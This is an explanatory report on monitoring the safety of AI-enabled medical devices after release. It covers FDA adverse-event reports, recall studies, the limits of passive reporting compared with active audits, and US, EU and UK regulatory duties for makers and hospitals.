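Six of the seven reports of contraindicated use concerned a consumer ECG device that detects irregular heart rhythms. In five of them, the device showed a normal rhythm while the user was having a heart attack, which it is not designed to detect. At least one person delayed seeking care as a result. These cases came to light because the heart attack soon became obvious. Someone with a milder heart problem who was reassured by a normal rhythm would have had less reason to complain.

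Other misuse seems to have left no reports. The FDA warned healthcare providers that some of them might not know the intended use of software that looks for blocked arteries in the brain, and that using it wrongly could lead to misdiagnosis, injury or death. The reviewers searched reports on such software and found none of this problem, although the letter may partly reflect events after the search ended.

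### Why the codes are a poor guide to the cause

The reports in the larger collection by Babic and colleagues are spread just as unevenly across devices. A blood-glucose meter with an app and a system that identifies microbes together account for 594 of the 943 reports (63%). The paper states that fewer than five devices account for more than 98%, but the four largest product codes in its table account for only 82%. Imaging triage software accounts for two reports.

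MAUDE sorts events into malfunctions (857 of the 943, or 91%), injuries (84, or 9%) and deaths (2). Both people who died had used the glucose meter, and neither of the relatives who called the maker blamed the meter. One injury followed a false-negative result from software that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries. The maker traced the false result to an analyst's mistake. Many of the glucose meter's "malfunctions" were also user errors, such as inserting an expired test strip. Improper use can appear under "malfunction" or "injury", so counting event types can't measure how common it is.

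Many reports also lack basic details. All 943 omit where the event happened, so nobody can use them to find a problem confined to one hospital. The date is missing from 32%. Babic and colleagues state that 73% don't record whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. (Their counts give 65%.)

A reported problem with an AI device may have nothing to do with its AI. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) examined 429 reports on AI devices and classified 108 (25%) as potentially related to AI. Another 148 (34.5%) contained too little information to classify. AI could therefore have contributed to at most 60% of these events, and the true share may be far lower.

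Researchers don't agree on how many reports there are. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* screened records by hand because the naming systems for medical devices have no codes specific to AI. One count is 489 reports (458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death) for the 691 devices cleared by July 2023, while Babic and colleagues found almost twice as many for a somewhat larger set of devices. Differences in how records were matched may help explain the gap.

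### Which devices do makers recall?

A recall is a maker's action to correct a product or take it off the market. For software, the correction is often an update. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. It counted each pairing of a recall number and a device as one event and found 182 events involving 60 devices. Based on the causes the makers gave, 109 events concerned diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 concerned delayed or lost function. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the numbers, though they come from public records that others can check.

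Recalls tend to come early. Lee and colleagues report that 43% of recall events occurred within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for devices cleared by the same route in general. Recently cleared devices inflate that figure, because they have not been on the market long enough to have late recalls. The team's survival analysis allows for this and also points to early recalls. An estimated 3.4% of devices had their first recall within a year, then about 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that.

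Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). They adjusted for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty, but not for whether the device included hardware. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, did include hardware in their analysis of 903 devices. Makers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of software-only devices. For a typical radiology device with hardware and no reported safety problems, the estimated risk of recall within a year was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. The uncertainty ranges for these estimates overlap widely, so missing validation may matter less than Lee and colleagues' odds ratio suggests.

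Ren and colleagues also examined which problems were associated with recalls. They combined MAUDE reports with safety notices that makers issued in 18 European countries and recorded for each device whether either source mentioned a given type of problem.

| Problem reported | Devices with the problem | Of these, recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Usage | 31 | 12 (39%) |
| Output | 26 | 10 (38%) |
| Software | 38 | 11 (29%) |

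In Ren and colleagues' model, a usage problem was associated with a 3.3 times higher risk of recall, but the 95% credible interval ran from 0.97 to 10.7. They write that usage problems "most often triggered recalls", but their coding shows only that a device had both a usage problem and a recall, and the two may have had different causes.

### Why a count of reports is not a failure rate

The number of reports depends on three things:

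reports = uses × failures per use × share of failures reported

MAUDE contains only the number on the left. Two very different devices can therefore have the same record.

| | Device A | Device B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Failures per 100,000 uses | 1 | 100 |
| Failures | 10 | 100 |
| Share reported | 100% | 10% |
| Reports | 10 | 10 |

One device could fail 100 times as often as another and still look equally safe to a hospital that compared their reports. If its maker discouraged complaints, it would look safer. Babic and colleagues suggest that the two products with the most reports may simply have makers that are unusually diligent about reporting.

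The problem also affects devices that don't use AI. According to *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters*, a study of devices for treating irregular heart rhythms, MAUDE doesn't record how many procedures doctors perform, so researchers can't use its figures to compare the risk of different systems.

Comparing one product with its own past has the same weakness. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes TruDi, a sinus surgery navigation system whose maker added machine learning in 2021. In about the three years before the change, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. To judge whether the AI made surgery more dangerous, an investigator would need the number of operations before and after it was added. Publicity about the AI could also make surgeons more likely to report a problem.

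### Are the devices safe, or do failures go unseen?

Low counts could mean that AI devices rarely fail or that few failures reach the database. The evidence should differ, at least in part, depending on which explanation is true.

| Evidence | If devices are safe and reporting works | If failures go unseen | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled devices | Most have a report | Many have none | About two-thirds have none in MAUDE |
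| Types of fault reported | Wrong outputs as well as visible faults | Mostly faults that users can see or check | Many mechanical faults and glucose readings |
| Active checks of outputs | Few errors | Many errors | Many errors in some tests |
| Software without hardware | Few recalls | Few recalls | 2.1% recalled |

The first three rows fit the second explanation better, although none is conclusive. A maker may find a fault in its own tests and recall the device before anyone is hurt, in which case the absence of reports is good news. The last row doesn't help us choose between the explanations, because software has no parts that break, but its errors are also harder to notice than a problem with a moving scanner arm.

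The data are stronger evidence of unreported errors than of unreported harm. Measuring harm would require following patients after wrong outputs and establishing which injuries a correct output would have prevented. Recall lists also have gaps. Lee and colleagues could not count software updates that makers didn't label as recalls. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received version updates. Some of those updates may have fixed errors that appear in neither database.

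### Passive reports compared with active checks

The nearest available measure of coverage is the share of recalled devices for which MAUDE held any report.

| Devices studied | Recalled | Recalled devices with a MAUDE report |
|---|---|---|
| 691, cleared by July 2023 | 40 | 14 (35%) |
| 903, authorised by August 2024 | 43 | 14 (33%) |

The two sets of devices overlap, so the second row does not independently confirm the first. In the second set, adding the European notices raises the share of recalled devices with a report in either source to 21 of 43 (49%). The notices add less warning than this suggests, because makers use them to announce corrective actions, so a notice may describe the same action as the recall.

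These shares probably overstate how often someone reported the fault before the recall. A device counts as covered if MAUDE contains any report about it, even one that came after the recall or concerned something else. But researchers may have missed reports that used a different form of the device's name.

Statisticians sometimes use the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate how many cases both missed. In the data of Ren and colleagues, MAUDE held reports on 52 devices, European regulators had notices on 41, and 16 devices appeared in both. If the two sources were independent, the total number of devices with problems would be about 133 (52 × 41 / 16), compared with the 77 that appear in at least one source. When applied to the recalled devices, the same method gives about 26 (14 × 15 / 8), but the known total is 43. The estimate is too low because a problem that appears in one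 source is more likely to appear in the other, so 133 may also be too low.

Active checks find far more errors than incident reports do. The program that Fang and colleagues tested missed 532 brain haemorrhages in one study, whereas Babic and colleagues found two reports for all imaging triage software over 14 years. The figures are not directly comparable, because a radiologist may find a haemorrhage that the program missed, and a maker doesn't have to report every wrong answer. Even so, a hospital would be wrong to take the two reports as a sign that the software is accurate.

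AI errors can occur without leading to recorded harm, as an example from Kenya shows. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a review of 1,469 patient encounters at 16 primary-care clinics that used a language model to advise clinicians. Reviewers found actively harmful advice in 115 encounters (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations reached the final notes. In a later trial with 9,691 patients, the rate of treatment failure after 14 days did not differ significantly between the groups, and investigators attributed no serious adverse events to the tool. A reporting system that collected only serious events could have received no reports while clinicians were regularly seeing harmful advice. It also would not have recorded the 118 encounters in the review in which an existing risk to the patient was fully mitigated.

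For some implants, registries offer a better comparison because they record operations whether or not anything goes wrong. In a 2024 study cited by Ren and colleagues, Hoogervorst and colleagues compared safety notices for knee implants with registry data on implants that performed unusually badly. They concluded that the two measure different aspects of safety and performance, so even good reporting would not replace a registry. None of the analyses of AI devices described here had a registry for comparison. A hospital could build a small local registry by logging every case the device processes and checking a random sample against later diagnoses. This would give the number of uses and an estimate of unreported errors.

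## What do regulators and professional bodies require, and who must act on an alarm?

In the US, the EU and Great Britain, the law puts most duties on a device's maker, although the hospital usually sees an alarm first. The table separates binding rules from advice and from duties that are not yet in force.

| | Binding now | Advice, drafts and future duties | Clearest mention of unusual inputs | Clearest mention of improper use |
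|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Incident reports; studies after release if the FDA orders them | FDA guidance on monitoring and planned changes | Draft guidance | Reporting rules, which include user error |
| European Union | Surveillance by the maker | AI Act duties, from August 2028 for most devices | AI Act, on input data and anomalies | Surveillance rules, which include systematic misuse |
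| Great Britain | Surveillance by the maker; inventory of radiology software | Royal College of Radiologists' guidance; draft 2026 regulations | The College's guidance | The College's guidance |

### United States

The FDA's reporting rules apply to both makers and hospitals. A maker normally has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, or a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it happened again. A hospital has ten working days to report a death to the FDA and the maker, or a serious injury to the maker. The rules also cover harm involving user error, so a hospital may have to report a serious injury that followed the use of a tool meant for adults on a child. A hospital does not have to report an alarm without an injury, so if its monitor finds 300 children's scans a month going to that tool, it can correct the router without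 telling anyone.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software goes further by encouraging makers to describe in their applications how they will detect changes in performance after release, including those caused by shifts in input data. But even final FDA guidance is advisory, so the agency has to make monitoring a condition of authorisation to require it for a particular device.

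The August 2025 guidance on predetermined change control plans is also advice, but a plan binds the maker once the FDA has authorised it. The plan can speed up the repair after an alarm if the maker foresaw the kind of repair needed. In September 2025 the FDA also asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use and what should trigger a response, but this request imposed no duties.

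The FDA can order a maker to study a device after release only if the device is of moderate or high risk (class II or III) and meets at least one of four criteria: its failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences, the FDA expects significant use in children, it stays in the body for more than a year, or it supports life outside a hospital or similar facility. The maker has up to 15 months to begin, and the FDA can normally require no more than 36 months of surveillance. A scanner upgrade six years after release could fall outside that period.

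### European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires makers to collect and analyse data on a device's quality, performance and safety throughout its life, in proportion to its risk. Their surveillance plans must include indicators and threshold values, which the makers choose. Makers must also use clinical follow-up to look for possible "systematic misuse or off-label use", though they can omit the follow-up if they justify the omission. This duty to look for improper use is the most explicit in any of the binding rules described here. It concerns patterns, so a router that sends hundreds of children's scans to an adult device would count, but one radiographer's mistake probably would not.

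Makers must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could change the balance of benefit and risk. They can count only the incidents they know about, so unreported errors weaken this safeguard too.

The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for hospitals, which count as "deployers" when they use a high-risk system. They must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. As far as they control the input data, they must ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. This comes close to requiring an input gate, but the Act does not specify a method. A hospital must suspend use and inform the maker and the authorities if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions. None of the other rules described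 here explicitly requires a hospital to stop using a device.

The Act also requires the maker to design the system so that overseers can spot anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. After release, the maker must collect and analyse performance data.

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union postponed these duties in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act. The duties now apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by existing safety laws, including medical devices, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The date for the separate list of high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act is 2 December 2027. MedTech Europe, the industry's trade body, also gives August 2028 for medical technologies. It describes the old date as August 2026, but the old date for these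 products was August 2027, so the delay is one year.

Some devices may have to meet the earlier date of December 2027. IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*, which describes the European Parliament's version of March 2026, notes that certain medical devices may fall under Annex III. That annex includes systems for triaging emergency patients. It is debatable whether this covers software that only reorders a radiologist's list of scans, so the maker of such a tool would be safer planning for the earlier date. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that some low-risk devices that makers certify themselves may be exempt from the high-risk duties.

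Medical devices will have to comply with both the AI Act and the device regulations. MedTech Europe (2026) had argued for a single route through the device regulations and objected that industrial AI received an exemption while medical devices did not. Parallel rules may well duplicate paperwork, but the device regulation places few duties on hospitals, where alarms first appear. Removing the AI Act's requirements without replacing them would therefore leave a regulatory gap there.

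### Great Britain

Great Britain's current surveillance rules for device manufacturers took effect in June 2025. They require a surveillance plan for each device and cut the usual deadline for reporting a serious incident to 15 days. An appendix to the Royal College of Radiologists' guidance dates these rules to 1 October 2024, but the UK government's *Implementation of the future regulations* confirms that they took effect in 2025. Northern Ireland follows EU rules.

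The October date belongs to a separate rule on medical radiation, which requires healthcare providers to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation. The inventory lists the company, the product, the current version, and the years in which the provider first installed the product and the current version. This helps a hospital find out which devices an alert concerns. However, it would not have revealed why recalls jumped in the Scottish mammograms, because the change there was in the mammography machines' software.

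The College's guidance is advisory but more practical than the law. The College asks each department to name a person responsible for monitoring, who reports regularly to the clinical director. That person should check whether all users use the AI as intended, whether it processes all relevant images promptly, and whether its findings are accurate. The College also recommends monitoring for changes in the patient population and comparing results across scanners. Each hospital sets its own audit frequency, sample size and alarm thresholds.

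The College asks for particular care after updates, citing a tool that measures lung nodules on CT. In an audit, the old and new versions of the tool disagreed about the number of nodules in 80% of cases when given the same scans. In about 20% of patients, the measured sizes differed enough to change the follow-up. The example shows that an update can change care, but the College doesn't say how many scans the audit included or which version was right, so we can't tell whether this update made the tool worse.

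### What the UK regulator's sandbox found

MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) covers seven products studied between April 2025 and March 2026 in a regulatory sandbox, where companies and a regulator try out rules on real products. It finds that surveillance rules are designed for discrete, detectable changes in performance, but some AI systems change continuously and in ways that are hard to observe. Makers still lack clear answers about what to monitor, how often, and which signals matter.

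One of the products, TORTUS, uses a language model to write notes of medical consultations. The testers detected possible out-of-scope content in about 39% of real-world notes with the guardrails off and 20% with them on. A device can therefore produce content outside its intended use even when its user does nothing unusual. According to the report, one of the two safety mechanisms, designed to stop users from manipulating the model, had no significant effect in real use. The other removes invented content and worked in both settings, so it may account for most of the drop. Since the report doesn't give a false-alarm rate for detecting out-of-scope content, neither percentage is a reliable measure of how often it occurred.

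HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* explains that, under MHRA guidance, products intended only to transcribe or summarise conversations are not medical devices. A note-taking product that begins to suggest diagnoses may therefore need regulation, but people may not notice the change unless someone monitors what the product writes.

The sandbox also examined human review as a safeguard. TORTUS had a precision of 0.989 in real use, and workshop participants expected doctors to check such a reliable product less carefully over time. MHRA recommends that makers monitor whether human review remains meaningful, perhaps by measuring how long doctors spend on it and how much they edit. These measures can have the same innocent explanations as short reading times and high agreement in radiology, so they justify only a closer look.

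Thresholds were difficult to set for almost every kind of product. Octopath, which examines tissue slides for cancer, had a sensitivity of about 91% that varied noticeably from week to week, so a strict statistical threshold could raise alarms about unimportant variation. Eye2Gene helps identify rare inherited eye diseases. Hospitals see few patients with these diseases and genetic tests are often inconclusive, so a strict statistical threshold could miss a serious decline in the product's performance. The MHRA therefore recommends that makers justify thresholds on clinical as well as statistical grounds.

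The most concrete example of managing planned changes came from an NHS tool that summarises patients' records. Its team routinely monitors measures such as the rate of invented content, and blocks any update that fails a threshold on the same measures.

Opinions differed on how much change such a plan should allow. The NHS tool's plan includes replacing the underlying language model. But MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* records a discussion on 11 February 2026 in which delegates thought that even switching to another version of the model would usually be too large a change. They agreed that extending a device from adults to children would probably need a new assessment. They also thought a plan should exclude any change the maker can't monitor adequately, although minimum monitoring requirements are "not presently defined".

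British law had no provisions for such plans during the sandbox. The MHRA published draft regulations on 8 May 2026 (Hill, 2026, *MHRA publishes draft statutory instrument*). They would let a maker agree on future software changes in advance (Latham & Watkins, *MHRA publishes draft amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations*). The MHRA says the draft provisions cover only devices that an independent approved body assesses, so the lowest-risk class would be excluded.

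### One alarm, from the hospital to the regulator

Suppose an English hospital's AI device for chest X-rays normally flags 10% of images. On Monday, the monitor raises an alarm because the device has flagged 30% of images from one X-ray machine. The person responsible for monitoring checks the image headers and finds that the machine received new software over the weekend.

The hospital can stop sending that machine's images to the device the same day, without permission from the maker or MHRA. Radiologists can read those images in the usual order in the meantime. The hospital then contacts the maker, which can check whether other customers with the same machine have the problem and whether a new threshold would solve it.

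The College advises staff to report any event that caused or almost caused an injury, or that affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment. It tells them to use both the hospital's own system and MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, whatever the maker decides to do. This advice applies if Monday's false flags led to unnecessary CT scans, but MHRA may never learn of the alarm if radiologists dismissed every false flag.

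The maker investigates the event and must report it to MHRA if it meets the legal definition of a serious incident. The maker may also have to warn other hospitals or change the device. MHRA can restrict or stop supply if the maker's response is inadequate, but it relies mainly on the reports it receives.

| | Data it usually holds | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Images, headers, reports, later diagnoses | Its own use of the device |
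| Platform supplier | Usage logs, processing times, failed cases | Delivery of images to the device |
| Maker | Development data, thresholds, complaints from all customers | Supply of the device or of one version |
| MHRA | Incident reports and makers' safety notices | Supply in the UK |

Nobody in this chain has all the evidence. The hospital can see that flags have risen, but not whether the same has happened elsewhere. The maker may know about other hospitals without knowing what patients were later diagnosed with. When one company supplies the device and another the platform, the College suggests that hospitals ask in advance who will produce the monitoring data. The College's register of AI tools can help a hospital find other hospitals that use the same product.

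Workshop delegates warned that returning to a process without AI may be unrealistic once a hospital has changed its staffing and workflows around the device. For example, a screening service that no longer employs enough people to grade retinal photographs could not replace the software at short notice. Before installing the device, the service should therefore decide who would do the work during a suspension.

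### Where responsibility is disputed

British makers are responsible for surveillance of their products, and NHS hospitals for managing the clinical risks of using them. Responsibility is harder to assign when a problem arises from both the product and how it is used. In the X-ray example, the AI device's maker changed nothing, the hospital may not have known that an upgrade could affect the device, and the X-ray machine's manufacturer may not have known which AI tools would read its images. The February workshop found similar uncertainty over who must keep a service running after a failure, because NHS safety standards emphasise the hospital's duties and the device regulations emphasise the maker's.

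Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* reports that 77% to 88% of respondents to a national call for evidence, depending on the group, considered the UK's liability framework insufficient or found gaps in it. It also reports that many clinicians did not know they could use Yellow Card for AI devices. The 761 respondents chose to take part, so the percentages may not represent everyone who works with these devices.

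The call for evidence informed the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), an independent advisory body that MHRA set up. The Commission recommends that contracts between makers and healthcare providers state who controls which risks. HTN explains that this could keep frontline staff from carrying all the responsibility after a device is released. HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, agrees in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026) that managing AI safety is not the job of a single organisation. An alarm could still go unanswered if each party expects another to act. A useful contract would therefore name the person who receives the alarm, set a deadline for the maker's reply and require each party to announce software changes in advance.

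### Should every device have a monitor?

The Commission recommends continuous, real-world monitoring of AI devices throughout their working lives. According to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), it also wants stronger enforcement powers and staged authorisation, in which new models start under close supervision. The government has yet to respond formally to these recommendations.

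The best argument for monitoring every device is that nobody can reliably predict which one will fail. An established product can fail after an upgrade to a machine that the product's maker doesn't control. Risk classes are an imperfect guide because makers can place some products in the lowest class themselves, and the Commission found that regulators know little about the risks of many of these products. Incident reports miss too many errors to supply the missing information.

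The argument for targeting audits is that expert time is scarce. The College recommends regular audits for devices with a high clinical risk and lighter checks for others, so that monitoring does not cancel out the time the AI saves. It calls funding and expertise essential but gives no figures for their cost. The audit of disagreements and agreements described earlier takes an expert almost six hours. Auditing each of a hospital's 20 devices this way four times a year would take about 467 hours, compared with 117 hours for only the five riskiest.

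Automated monitoring takes less time per case but produces false alarms. If each of the 20 devices has one daily three-sigma chart, the hospital can expect about 20 false alarms a year. With five independent charts per device, it can expect about 100, and someone has to investigate them all. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, which supplied research to the Commission, said the real test will be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the scale needed.

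The two positions are compatible if the compulsory part is small. Every hospital could record software versions, count how many cases each device processes and flags, and compare patients' ages with the age range on the device's label, mostly from data it already has. Expert audits could then focus on devices whose errors would do the most harm and on those with unexplained changes. Rare-disease tools would need a different approach, such as pooling cases from several hospitals, because one hospital might wait years for enough patients.

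### Does any rule limit false alarms or missed problems?

None of the laws and guidance described here sets a maximum false-alarm rate or a minimum coverage for a monitor. The EU requires threshold values but lets the maker choose them. The College leaves thresholds to each hospital, and the rise in disagreement it describes, from 3% to 8%, is only an example. Some members of the sandbox's expert committee wanted automated transcription to make fewer than 1 error in 100, but that standard would apply to the product rather than the monitor. Clinicians in the same discussion acknowledged that they could not guarantee 99% accuracy in their own notes.

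A useless monitor could meet a limit on false alarms alone by never raising an alarm, or a limit on missed problems alone by raising one every day. Coverage is also hard to regulate because nobody has a complete list of the problems that occur. A regulator could instead require makers to report results for a fixed set of simulated faults. For example, a maker might state that its monitor detects a rise to 3% knee images within five days in 90% of tests, with an average of 300 days between false alarms. Hospitals could then compare monitors before buying them and work out how many staff they need to respond to the alarms.
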